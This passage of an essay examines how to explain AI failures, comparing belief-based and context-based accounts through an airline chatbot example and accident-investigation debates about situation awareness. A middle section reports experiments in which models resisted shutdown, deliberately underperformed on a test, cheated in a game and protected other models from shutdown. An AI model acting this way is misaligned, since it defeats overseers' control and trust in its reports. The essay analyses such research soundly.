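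People also ascribe beliefs on weaker grounds than Byers requires. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming. Because of this long-running pattern, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, and we would take it back if we found out she was pretending. The same paper argues that beliefs and desires are among the more plausible mental states to ascribe to language models, because we often ascribe them from stable patterns of behaviour. So the dispositional view of belief that leads Byers to a negative verdict can also lead to a cautiously positive one.

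*The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) offers a different reason to side with Byers. Broersen grants that chatbots answer so many questions correctly that we may credit them with knowledge, but argues that they do not base their own conversational behaviour on it. He thinks that more data and training will not help, because the core technique is at fault. If he is right, the customer cannot infer that the assistant will follow the policy just because it states the policy correctly. However, Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that large models make strong use of belief-like states is evidence against Broersen's view. Engineers can test this directly by asking an assistant to state the rule and then giving it refunds to process.

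The rest of the argument appeals to human forms of life. Better performance will not answer it, because it concerns whether a system belongs to the practices in which people ask each other for reasons and hold each other to what they say. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses *deflationism* to mean the view that no ascription of mental states to language models is accurate or appropriate. Byers's position is close to this view, but Edwards and Potter's is not, since they decline to judge such ascriptions even when they are about people.

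### Accounts of behaviour and causes of behaviour

The social psychologist Anthony Manstead left discourse research out of a survey of his field's methods, explaining in a passage Potter quotes that such work seems more concerned with "how behaviour is constructed than how it is caused". Potter replies that Manstead comes close to equating science with one theory, that inner states drive behaviour. He adds that experimenters rarely describe carefully what happens in their own experiments. By contrast, physicists at CERN spent more time working out how their particle detector operated than using it to test theories.

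Potter makes a good case that his work is scientific, but Manstead's distinction still holds. A complete description of how R made his view sound reluctant does not tell us what would have led him to support votes for all, and an explanation of his position has to tell us that by the interventionist standard. There is also no talk to analyse if an AI agent cancels the wrong booking without writing anything about it.

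The false refund reply suits discursive psychology better, because the failure is itself a piece of talk. It follows a question, and in the text language models train on, answers usually follow questions. Drawing on Edwards and Potter, an engineer could hypothesise that the customer's question helped cause the invented rule. She would need an experiment to confirm this, such as having customers mention refunds without asking anything. If the assistant then stopped inventing rules, she would have found a cause in the sequence of the conversation.

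With a language model, researchers can also avoid the circularity by intervening on an internal state and checking the effect on behaviour that was not used to identify it. The psychologists whom Edwards and Potter criticised could not do this. The same method could also help explain variability. If the assistant promises refunds only to upset customers, an intervention could show whether it represents a different rule for them or represents the same rule and departs from it.

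### What an engineer does by writing "the model believed"

In *Discourse, cognition and social practices*, Edwards (2006) describes a police interrogation in which the speakers treat some parts of a suspect's action as more intentional than others, in ways that match how the law defines crimes. Different answers about what the suspect intended lead to different charges.

The wording of an incident report on the refund reply can also affect who is blamed. "The model believed that the rule existed" makes the reply an honest mistake and directs attention to the model and whoever built it. "The model made up a rule" describes the same reply but makes it sound like misconduct. "The prompt did not include the policy" points to the airline's own staff, and "training rewarded guessing" points to the developer. Vaguer wording, such as "a gap in policy coverage", can avoid blaming anyone. Similarly,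 one of the counsellors whom Edwards and Potter recorded tells a quarrelling couple that what has "happened" is a kind of vicious circle, and such descriptions of a situation tend to put less blame on people.

This analysis gives readers a reason to ask which rival account a sentence draws attention away from, and whether anyone tested that account. It does not show that any of these sentences is false. An engineer employed by the airline has an interest in blaming the model, but the model may still be at fault.

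The same caution applies when the assistant explains itself. Suppose the customer complains, and it replies, "I'm sorry, I believed that this was our current policy." Like R's professed dislike of apartheid, the apology responds to a suspicion, here that the assistant had deceived her. It is also what a polite employee would say. Engineers who copied it into their report as the cause of the first reply would be treating a response to a complaint as a measurement of the assistant's internal state.

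Ascribing a belief to someone can also change that person. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that when people ascribe beliefs and intentions to each other, they partly regulate each other's conduct, which philosophers call *mindshaping*. If a woman has told her friends that she believes eating meat is wrong, they will challenge her when she orders a steak, and she may change either her order or her opinion. On this view, beliefs are a good guide to human behaviour in part because people try to live up to the beliefs that others ascribe to them. That would help to explain why we can learn so much about a person from a single performance, as Byers says we can, without assuming a separate inner item behind each belief.

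An incident report puts that kind of pressure on an assistant only if someone feeds the text back into it, through a prompt or training. Engineers might, for example, add to the prompt, "You know that only the published policy counts." This sentence both ascribes knowledge and gives an instruction, and it could bring about the behaviour it describes. To test whether the word "know" has any effect, they could replace the sentence with "Answer only from the published policy" and compare the replies.

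## Explaining failures by practices and context

An engineer can test a practice-based explanation by replacing one sentence in the assistant's prompt and counting the false refund promises. She can see how behaviour changes with circumstances without saying what the assistant believes. The idea that surroundings can explain so much behaviour comes partly from robotics and partly from studies of people using machines.

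### Acting without a model of the world

In the 1980s, most roboticists built machines that turned sensor readings into an internal model of the room, planned a route through it, and then moved. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built robots without such a model. They ran several simple behaviours at once, such as wandering and backing away from obstacles, each linking sensors fairly directly to motors. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he concluded that a robot could use the world as its own model, since it could always look again. In *LLMs and the Human Condition*, Wallis (2024) contrasts early football-playing robots, which waited for the ball to stop before deciding what to do, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which wanders at random and turns away when it touches a chair or a cat.

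If an early Roomba leaves a corner dusty, the explanation is the shape of the corner, the position of the furniture and the robot's random route. A false map cannot be the explanation, because the machine has no map. Later Roombas do build maps, and moving a sofa can make the map wrong. The kind of explanation available therefore depends partly on how the machine works, which an observer cannot learn from the dusty corner alone.

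The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about people in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist may plan her route down a set of rapids, but once in the water she responds to the current with whatever skills she has. For Suchman, the plan helps put her in a good position to use those skills but does not control each stroke. Suchman also filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which inferred what they were doing from the few actions it could detect. When people did something its designers had not planned for but that produced the expected signals, the system gave them instructions for a different situation. Suchman explained these failures by comparing what the people could see with what the machine could detect.

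### Homework before cereal

Wallis applies this approach to conversation, using a recorded exchange between a mother and her child. The child says he is hungry, and his mother asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework. He says yes and asks what there is to eat. She asks to read the homework, then quizzes him on the capital of Brazil. He says Rio de Janeiro, corrects himself when she tells him to think about it, and asks whether he can eat now. She promises him something later and asks for the capital of Venezuela. She offers him cereal only after he answers "Caracas."

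The mother says nothing about food for most of the exchange, yet both speakers follow it easily. AI researchers have traditionally explained this by supposing that each speaker works out what the other believes and wants. Wallis proposes instead that people learn *practices* by imitation. A practice is a familiar sequence with a beginning, a middle and an end. "I'm hungry" usually begins one that ends with food. The mother's question instead begins another familiar practice, checking homework. The child has to decide whether to go along with her or keep asking for food. He can predict where each choice leads because he has been through both practices before, so he needs no theory about why his mother is talking about geography. Wallis suggests that a sheepdog can likewise anticipate what a ewe will do without modelling her mind.

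Wallis calls a society an "ecology" of practices because its practices depend on each other. Going to the refrigerator when hungry works only if someone has done the weekly shopping, which works only if there are supermarkets. On this view, much of what people write describes practices, and a language model trained on it learns to continue them. Given "I'm hungry", the model continues the practice of a parent feeding a child, and if the prompt mentions that the child likes cereal, it will probably offer cereal. In the airline case, the customer's question begins a practice in which an employee states the refund period. The assistant states a refund period, although this airline doesn't have one.

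This explains why the false reply sounds like a true one. But Wallis offers the account as a hypothesis about language models and does not test it. Othello-GPT is evidence against its strongest form, because that model continued games partly by keeping an internal record of the board. A model that continues customer-service conversations well might likewise need to keep track of the ticket. Wallis's account of the child also still includes mental states, since he wants food, remembers past occasions and recognises what his mother is doing. It leaves out only his beliefs about her mind.

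### Turning a practice into a test

To test an explanation of this kind, engineers first have to describe the failure so that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it occurred. They could write "The assistant states a refund period that is not in the published terms", but not "The assistant lies about refunds", because readers might disagree about whether it meant to deceive.

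Next they list the circumstances that might matter. Friedman and Duede treat a language model's environment as a conversation and distinguish four things that researchers can vary:

- **The weights and the standing system instructions.** The airline could compare two versions of the model, or delete an instruction to always give a definite answer.
- **The prompt.** The customer could ask for information, ask for help with a complaint, or put the same sentences in a different order.
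- **The tools.** The assistant could have access to a policy database, or only to the booking system.
- **The context window**, which holds the earlier conversation that the model can draw on. An angry exchange about baggage might come before the refund question, or nothing might.

The engineers then change one circumstance at a time and report the effect on the failure rate, as in the test with and without the policy document. That test also needs a control, because any official document might reduce the false promises by making the assistant more cautious. The control could be a baggage policy of the same length, which should make little difference if the missing refund policy was the cause. Adding it makes the test more severe. Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

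Friedman and Duede give an example from Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models next debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. When Geng's team repeated the test, both the stated opinions and the choices had shifted. Geng's team calls this a change of belief, but Friedman and Duede point out that one can report the result without the word "belief". Someone deploying a model still learns that long conversations can change what the model does, even without persuasion.

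### Why Friedman and Duede start with behaviour

Friedman and Duede also have a philosophical reason to vary the context. They think probes are too coarse to detect the distinction between belief and *acceptance*, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A homeowner may believe that a new roof will cost £8,000 but accept, when deciding whether she can afford it, that it will cost £10,000. Her belief should change with the evidence but not with the context, whereas what she accepts can change with what is at stake.

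A probe that marks "tickets are refundable for 30 days" as true in a customer chat could be detecting either state. Both can affect what the assistant writes, appear across many topics and be fairly consistent. To tell them apart, Friedman and Duede would change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. For example, engineers could give the assistant the same documents and ask about the refund rule in a casual chat and in a draft for the airline's lawyers. If the assistant stated the rule only in the chat, that would suggest acceptance.

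But an assistant that believed in the rule might also leave it out of a legal draft out of caution. Behaviour alone does not distinguish these possibilities, but applying the same probe to both conversations might help. Friedman and Duede reply that designing the data for such a probe would itself be a research task. That is a good reason to distrust current probes, most of which are trained on isolated sentences, but it does not rule out a probe that could make the distinction.

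Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. When Anthropic's model Claude composes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on one rhyme while a rival rhyme still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as evidence that the model is not committed to its choice in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede answer that people committed to a plan often design it so that they can switch to a backup. Since the internal evidence is the same on both readings, they would look at how the model behaves when its first plan fails.

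Their model for this approach is a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who complained that their field was studying neural circuits without studying behaviour carefully enough. The article argues that nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather in isolation. Its more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark using a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each alters its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that signals across the whole body mostly come from other fish, while prey affect a small area. They then applied small, local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

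The example supports studying behaviour first, but it gives little support for leaving out internal states, because watching the fish hunt led the researchers to a mechanism inside the fish.

Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog*. As Friedman and Duede report, they hold that findings about a model's internal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being part of its neural circuitry. Recording only the firing of neurons would never reveal it, yet explaining how the brain works would require it. The analogy is weaker for a language model, because the weights and the program that runs them determine the probability of each output, leaving no room for a further module. Researchers could still miss an important pattern by looking at components one at a time.

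Cappelen and Dever offer little support for avoiding mental explanations, since they argue in the same work that language models have desires. If they are right that internal evidence is unnecessary, engineers could ascribe a desire to the assistant based on its behaviour alone.

### Models that resisted being shut down

In 2025, two research teams explained the same failure in different ways and could settle part of the disagreement by changing the prompt. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported the original experiments in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. They gave models simple maths problems, and partway through, each model received a notice that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

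The team added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" in case the models had not known that they were supposed to allow it. Three OpenAI models still interfered with shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, and several other models had never interfered.

The team then varied other circumstances. Telling the models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished reduced interference, but codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's system prompt made interference more common, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority. Writing "the machine" instead of "yourself" made interference less common in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the model would "never run again" made it substantially more common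 in every model tested. This result suggested self-preservation, but the team noted that the scenario was unrealistic and the models might have treated it as fiction. When asked to explain themselves, the models often wrote that they had needed to finish the task.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reran a version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a stricter measure that counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Looking around first counted as a failure. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

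| Instruction about shutdown | When the notice came | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | During the task | 7% |
| Allow it if it happens | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing it takes precedence over all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | During the task | 100% |
| No clarified instruction | After the task | 100% |

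OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under both versions of the clarified instructions and when the notice came after the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and no clear order of priority. Each time Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it had written before acting that it had to finish the task or save its progress.

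A perfect score does not mean that a failure is impossible. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

That is about 0.3 per cent for 1,000 runs and 0.6 per cent for 500. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, an airline handling 10,000 conversations a day could still have 30 failures a day. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that larger samples or a modified environment might bring the resistance back.

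Others obtained similar results. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project in which o4-mini interfered in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with wording modelled on DeepMind's. A commenter on the Palisade report tried another wording, reasoning that developers reward reasoning models for succeeding at tasks with checkable answers, so the models may act as if they are always being graded. The commenter's prompt said that the model would earn points for finishing the task unless a shutdown notice came, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. Interference fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. The commenter had adjusted the wording using the other two models, so o3 provides the fairest test. This practice-based explanation cites training history, and it led to a prediction that came true.

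### What the clarified instructions leave open

Clearer instructions did not always work in Palisade's experiments. Some models still interfered with shutdown when told that allowing it "should take priority over literally any other instruction", which was Palisade's most emphatic wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found Palisade's prompts less effective than their own when they tried them in their own environment. In February 2026, Palisade reported a demonstration of shutdown resistance on a robot. Explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

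The two teams disagree less about the cause than the headlines suggested. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reported that models might be developing a "survival drive". But Palisade Research says in *Help keep AI under human control* (2025) that models resisted shutdown to keep pursuing their goals, and that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. A model could resist shutdown to finish some maths problems without caring about its own survival.

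Does full compliance show that there is no survival drive? A toy model helps here. Let *t* be the pull of the unfinished task, *s* the pull of survival and *i* the pull of the instruction to allow shutdown, and suppose that the model resists whenever

*t* + *s* > *i*.

Clarifying the instruction increases *i* and may also reduce *t*. Sending the notice after the task sets *t* to zero. If the model complies in both conditions, then *i* is at least as large as *t* + *s* in the first and at least as large as *s* in the second. Neither result shows that *s* is zero. To measure *s*, researchers would have to remove both the unfinished task and the instruction, then see whether the model preferred to keep running. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the model may have a mild preference for this. They claim only that this environment is a poor place to look for one, which seems right.

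Some readers of their report thought "ambiguity" was the wrong word. One compared the model to a student taking a maths quiz who has been told to let anyone take her pen, and said it would be odd for her to hide it. The reply was that the model is more like a player in an escape room who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game early. The player may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. This possibility often appeared in Gemini's written reasoning.

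Another reader argued that the model recognises that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but gives explicit instructions more weight. On this view, a clearer prompt suppresses the reasoning in one case, but it will recur whenever staying switched on is useful, which is nearly always. Nanda replied that a goal adopted from the prompt is much less worrying than one that a model carries between conversations, because developers can change a prompt. Researchers can test which kind of goal is involved by varying the task, instructions and setting and checking whether the model still resists shutdown. If it resisted everywhere, a list of circumstances would no longer explain the resistance very well.

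### The chimpanzee comparison

A wider dispute concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced famous anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

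Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in scheming research, including a reliance on anecdote. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. Few retellings mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. The Palisade experiments are much less open to this objection because the team reported rates and published its transcripts.

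The second weakness is *missing controls*. In a study of models that deliberately underperform, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same. The original shutdown reports also lacked a control, because they did not show what a model would do if shutdown did not conflict with its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added this control by sending the shutdown notice after the task.

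Summerfield and colleagues also find the *theory* weak because researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming. They regard the shutdown experiments as a case of contradictory instructions and compare them to a harmless one. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A but is also given information that dessert B is better, and it wavers between them. They say this is formally the same finding, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

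The reader's point about staying switched on is a good reply to the dessert comparison. A model nearly always has to keep running to complete a task, but it rarely needs dessert B. The conflict over shutdown could therefore recur across many tasks, unlike the conflict over desserts. But results from a single set of maths problems cannot confirm a prediction about many settings.

Their remaining objection is to mentalistic wording. They count 137 uses of forms of "pretend" in one paper, and argue that it is unclear what pretending means for a system without a single identity of its own. Such wording is still in use. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers called this "peer preservation" and suggested that it might reflect "AI solidarity". One could also say that the models acted this way more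 often when the scenario included other models they knew about, and that human writing contains many examples of people protecting each other. That description leaves open whether anything like solidarity is involved, and a developer can use it to decide what to change.

Defenders of scheming research can fairly answer that an anecdote is sometimes enough, since a single well-documented run refutes the claim that a model always allows shutdown when told to. Palisade calls such results *existence proofs* and agrees that they reveal less than one would like about when and why models behave as they do. Summerfield and colleagues do not think scheming is impossible, and they allow that it can be reasonable to ascribe human-like states to a model based on how it functions. They object to doing so when the experiment has not ruled out a simpler explanation.

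### Untried contexts and hidden differences

Rates describe only the contexts that have been tested. If 20 features of a conversation can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million, and running each one 1,000 times would take about a billion conversations. Friedman and Duede accept that one cannot simply infer from one context what a model will do in another, and they regard this caution as an advantage of their approach. The caution is less useful to an airline that must decide by tomorrow whether to deploy an assistant. A well-tested claim about what the assistant represents would at least let the airline predict its replies in untested situations, though the prediction might be wrong.

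Testing one circumstance at a time can also hide a cause. In an experiment from *Why did my model do that?* (Aditya and Gerson, 2026), the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It found a file showing that the company's main client, in Myanmar, was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Moving the company to Sweden reduced this only to 59 per cent, so the country seemed to matter little. But after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19 per cent to 3. The other reasons had been enough to produce most of the warnings by themselves. Similarly, the threat of replacement in the shutdown experiments may make a difference only when the instructions leave the priority unclear.

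Changing a task can also introduce a new influence on the model's behaviour. Aditya and Gerson presented a number-guessing test as a casual game to see whether lower stakes would reduce cheating, and cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. But in its written reasoning, the model more often described the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Lower stakes alone may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the measured drop.

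Two prompts can also look equivalent to a tester and still affect the model differently. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), describe an arithmetic test in which a document said that any model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would lose some of its abilities. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it took the document to mean that the user *wanted* a low score. To check this, the researchers added a sentence saying that the aim was to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in about 35 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 4.2 per cent only after they rewrote and rearranged the document more thoroughly. If they had stopped after adding the sentence, they might have attributed the remaining cases to self-preservation.

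The researchers found the better change by reading the model's reasoning. Such text can be misleading, but it helped them see that the sentence they had added was not having the effect they intended. In other experiments, a model may detect that it is being tested, which is another difference the tester did not intend.

### Whether "context" brings representation back in

A language model's circumstances can affect its output only through the tokens it receives and what it computes from them. Explaining a failure by its context therefore assumes that the model somehow registers that context, and "registers" might just mean "represents".

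An internal state need not be a representation to help explain what a system does. A Roomba turns when it hits a chair because its bumper closes a switch, and we can explain this without saying that the switch stands for a chair. Likewise, adding the policy document changes the assistant's activations, which change its reply. This explanation requires the activations to differ with and without the document, but it does not require any of them to be *about* refunds.

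The suspicion is better founded when researchers describe the context by how the model interprets it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda explain the resistance as an attempt to complete what the model "perceives as the primary goal". Aditya and Gerson say that a prompt change should target a variable such as whether the model thinks the user is acting unethically. Both descriptions attribute content to the model. Researchers can usually restate them as descriptions of the text, for example that the prompt contained two conflicting instructions and no sentence ranking them.

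This restatement does not quite work in the shutdown case. Palisade's most emphatic prompt *did* rank the instructions, and it means much the same to a human reader as DeepMind's. But DeepMind's wording stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, while Palisade's only reduced it, so we cannot fully predict the models' behavior from what the prompts mean to us.

Researchers could keep testing wordings and publish a list of those that work. They could also look for an internal state that differs between the two prompts, change it directly, and see whether resistance rises or falls as predicted under untested wordings. If they found such a state, saying that the model represents the task as more important than the shutdown would explain why the listed wordings work. Otherwise, the list might be the best explanation available. Palisade plans to use steering on models with public weights, which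 would be one way to find out.

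## Human error, accident reports and AI incident reports

Accident investigators have long had to choose between explaining a crash by what was in the operator's mind and explaining it by the operator's surroundings. If a crew takes off from the wrong runway, investigators can cite the pilots' false belief about where they were, or the signs, lights and charts they had to go by. Since the 1990s, explanations of the first kind have often used the term *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is going on around you. In the best-known model, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, a pilot with good situation awareness sees the fuel gauge, realises it is low for this stage of the flight, and foresees that the plane will not reach its destination. Saying that a pilot *lost* situation awareness is a representational explanation, because it attributes the crash to a wrong or incomplete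 picture of the world.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable. A man has to type one number when his screen shows A and another when it shows B. One day he types the A number when the screen shows B, and the machine blows up. Some people say he made an error and nothing else needs explaining. Others blame the managers and designers, who protest that they never typed the number and didn't know what would happen. Woods and colleagues hold that an investigation should start from an error, not end with it. They also regard deciding whose error it was as more a social and psychological matter than a technical one.

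### Flach's circle and folk models

The psychologist John Flach objected early to using situation awareness as an explanation. He accepted the term as a description of something worth studying, but warned that as a cause it was a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" (*Situation Awareness*, 1995). The safety researcher Sidney Dekker later presented this warning as a case of circular reasoning, in which a crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and the evidence of their complacency is that they lost situation awareness.

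Discursive psychologists made the same complaint about attitudes inferred from talk, and the remedy is the same. Investigators need evidence of the mental state besides the accident itself. If the cockpit recorder recorded the captain announcing runway 18 while the plane stood on runway 9, they could cite the captain's false belief without circularity.

Charles Billings made a similar objection in a commentary at a 1995 conference, printed in the proceedings, Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. He said that one should not use an abstraction to explain an error, but he found the term "situation awareness" useful in design. He used a distinction between the awareness an operator actually has, the best awareness attainable with the information supplied, and an ideal awareness that fully matches the facts. If expert operators keep falling short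 of what is attainable, the displays or the training need improvement. If even the attainable level is too low, the operators never received the information they needed in a usable form.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) broadened the criticism to *folk models*, common-sense explanations that pass for scientific ones. Their main example is complacency about automation, the idea that people stop checking a machine that usually works. They argue that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad concept into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommend focusing less on inferred mental states and more on characteristics of performance. For example, an investigator could report how often a pilot looked at a gauge and compare this with how often its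 reading changed.

The objection that such explanations can't be refuted applies more to complacency than to more specific claims. A recording could refute the claim that the crew believed they were at 5,000 feet, but the claim that they were complacent is much harder to refute if the only sign of complacency is that they missed something.

### Hindsight

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that a "loss" of awareness is only the difference between what the operator knew at the time and what the investigator knows now. After an accident, the investigator knows which facts mattered and can always find one that the operator lacked.

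A calculation with invented numbers shows how easy this is. Suppose that 40 facts bear on the safety of a flight, and that a competent pilot has each of them in mind with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that she lacks at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

An investigator could then find lost awareness on 87 of every 100 flights, nearly all of which landed safely. Finding a gap in awareness after a crash is therefore weak evidence that the gap caused the crash, unless the same gap is rarer on uneventful flights or there is other reason to think the crash would not have happened without it.

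Dekker reports that 85 per cent of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. He cites *Human factors in fatal aircraft accidents*, so the figure may not hold for less serious accidents, and a report can refer to lost awareness without calling it the cause. He also says that American investigators combined complacency and lost awareness "in all their circularity" to explain why the crew in a 2006 crash that killed 49 people at Lexington, Kentucky, had taken off from the wrong runway.

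Taking the wrong runway is good evidence that the pilots did not know where they were, since hardly anyone would do it knowingly. But this inference explains little, because it leaves open how two trained pilots came to be mistaken. Attributing the mistake to "complacency" is circular if the mistake is the only evidence of complacency.

Dekker worries most about how "situation awareness" is used in court. He describes a prosecutor who argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and had *therefore* been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. In another case, a coroner attributed the deaths of three British soldiers, killed by a bomb from an American jet in Afghanistan, to a loss of "situational awareness" because the crew were looking at the wrong village. Dekker also imagines a lawyer cross-examining a doctor. The lawyer ends the questioning once the doctor has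 agreed that good care requires accurate situation awareness and admitted not knowing that a drug combination had harmed the patient 18 years earlier in another state.

The bombing case suggests that Dekker goes too far in treating lost awareness as only hindsight. If the crew were looking at the wrong village, they had a specific false belief, and correcting it would presumably have stopped them from dropping the bomb, which makes the belief a cause on the interventionist account. Hindsight is a much bigger problem for the further claim that the crew *should* have known better. The phrase "lost situation awareness" combines the two claims, because saying that the crew lost awareness implies that they once had it or should have had it.

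### Measuring awareness

De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, tried to settle the dispute with a distinction from measurement theory. Some measurements are *representational*, which here means that the numbers mirror relations among real things, as weights do for rocks. Others are *operational*, which means that the measuring procedure defines what is measured, and the result is good if it predicts well. A quality-of-life questionnaire might help predict suicide without measuring any single thing inside the patient. De Winter puts situation awareness near the operational end and cites Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in support, who replied to Dekker in 2008 that it makes no sense to ask whether such a construct is false.

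Dekker calls this an "ethical cop-out", because investigators and courts treat lost awareness as a real event in a person's head. A more basic difficulty is that if a measuring procedure defines situation awareness, one can't say that a pilot lost it unless someone carried out the procedure. Nobody had measured the pilots at Lexington, so de Winter's defence supports laboratory studies but not the accident reports that Dekker objects to.

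*Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), an editorial introducing the dispute, summarises Endsley's reply to Dekker. She holds that situation awareness is a valid concept, helps designers to improve systems, and does not imply that the operator is to blame. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that critics have misread her model.

Her best evidence comes from experiments that measure awareness separately from performance. In one common method, researchers freeze a simulator without warning, hide the displays and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are. This avoids Flach's circle because the pilot answers before anyone knows how the flight will end. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite her review of 243 studies, in which 89 per cent of those using objective measures found that awareness predicted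 performance. The average correlation was 0.46, so awareness scores accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues found in their review that such measures do not correlate well with performance. Endsley and Sasangohar answer that the review ignored which aspects of awareness should matter for which tasks. They may be right, but their objection is weak unless researchers specify the expected links in advance. De Winter has moved towards the critics. In 2024, he and Yke Bauke Eisma cited Dekker and Hollnagel's article when arguing that their own field relies on invalid concepts.

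A correlation of 0.46 in simulators is good evidence that awareness is worth measuring. But an investigator cannot use it to infer from wreckage that an operator lost awareness, because no one measured that operator's awareness at the time.

### Awareness as a property of the whole system

In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton accept most of Dekker's criticism but keep the concept of situation awareness. They argue that awareness belongs to a whole system of people, machines and documents, and arises from the exchanges among them. Investigators can then trace where information was at each point, without having to guess what was in anyone's head.

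Their example is a 2007 collision near Kerang, Australia, in which a lorry hit a passenger train at a level crossing and 11 passengers died. The official investigators found no causal role for the train, the lorry, the road or the warning lights. They concluded that the driver had not responded to the warnings in time, for reasons they could not determine. Prosecutors charged him with failing to keep a proper lookout, and a jury acquitted him.

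Salmon and colleagues found other contributing factors. Reports of earlier near misses at the crossing had not spread through the rail system. A tight budget and a risk assessment that understated the danger had delayed the installation of barriers. Features of the site hid the approaching train. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and when he checked the lights he did not perceive them to be flashing.

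This is a much better explanation than "he lost situation awareness", and it names things that someone could have changed. But the phrase "the system lost situation awareness" may add little to it. When Salmon and colleagues rewrite Flach's circle for systems, they answer that the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property, which arises from interactions among the parts. Awareness would be just as emergent at every crossing where nothing went wrong, so this doesn't explain why it was lost. Endsley rejects the idea that a system can have situation awareness because a report or a display can hold data but is not aware of anything.

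The explanation still refers to the driver's mind. He had driven over the crossing about 350 times without meeting a train, which matters because it probably led him to expect none. A habit of driving on, without any expectation, would not explain why he looked at the flashing lights and did not see them flash.

### Sorting the causes of AI incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident research to AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers and email. It sorts the causes of incidents into three categories.

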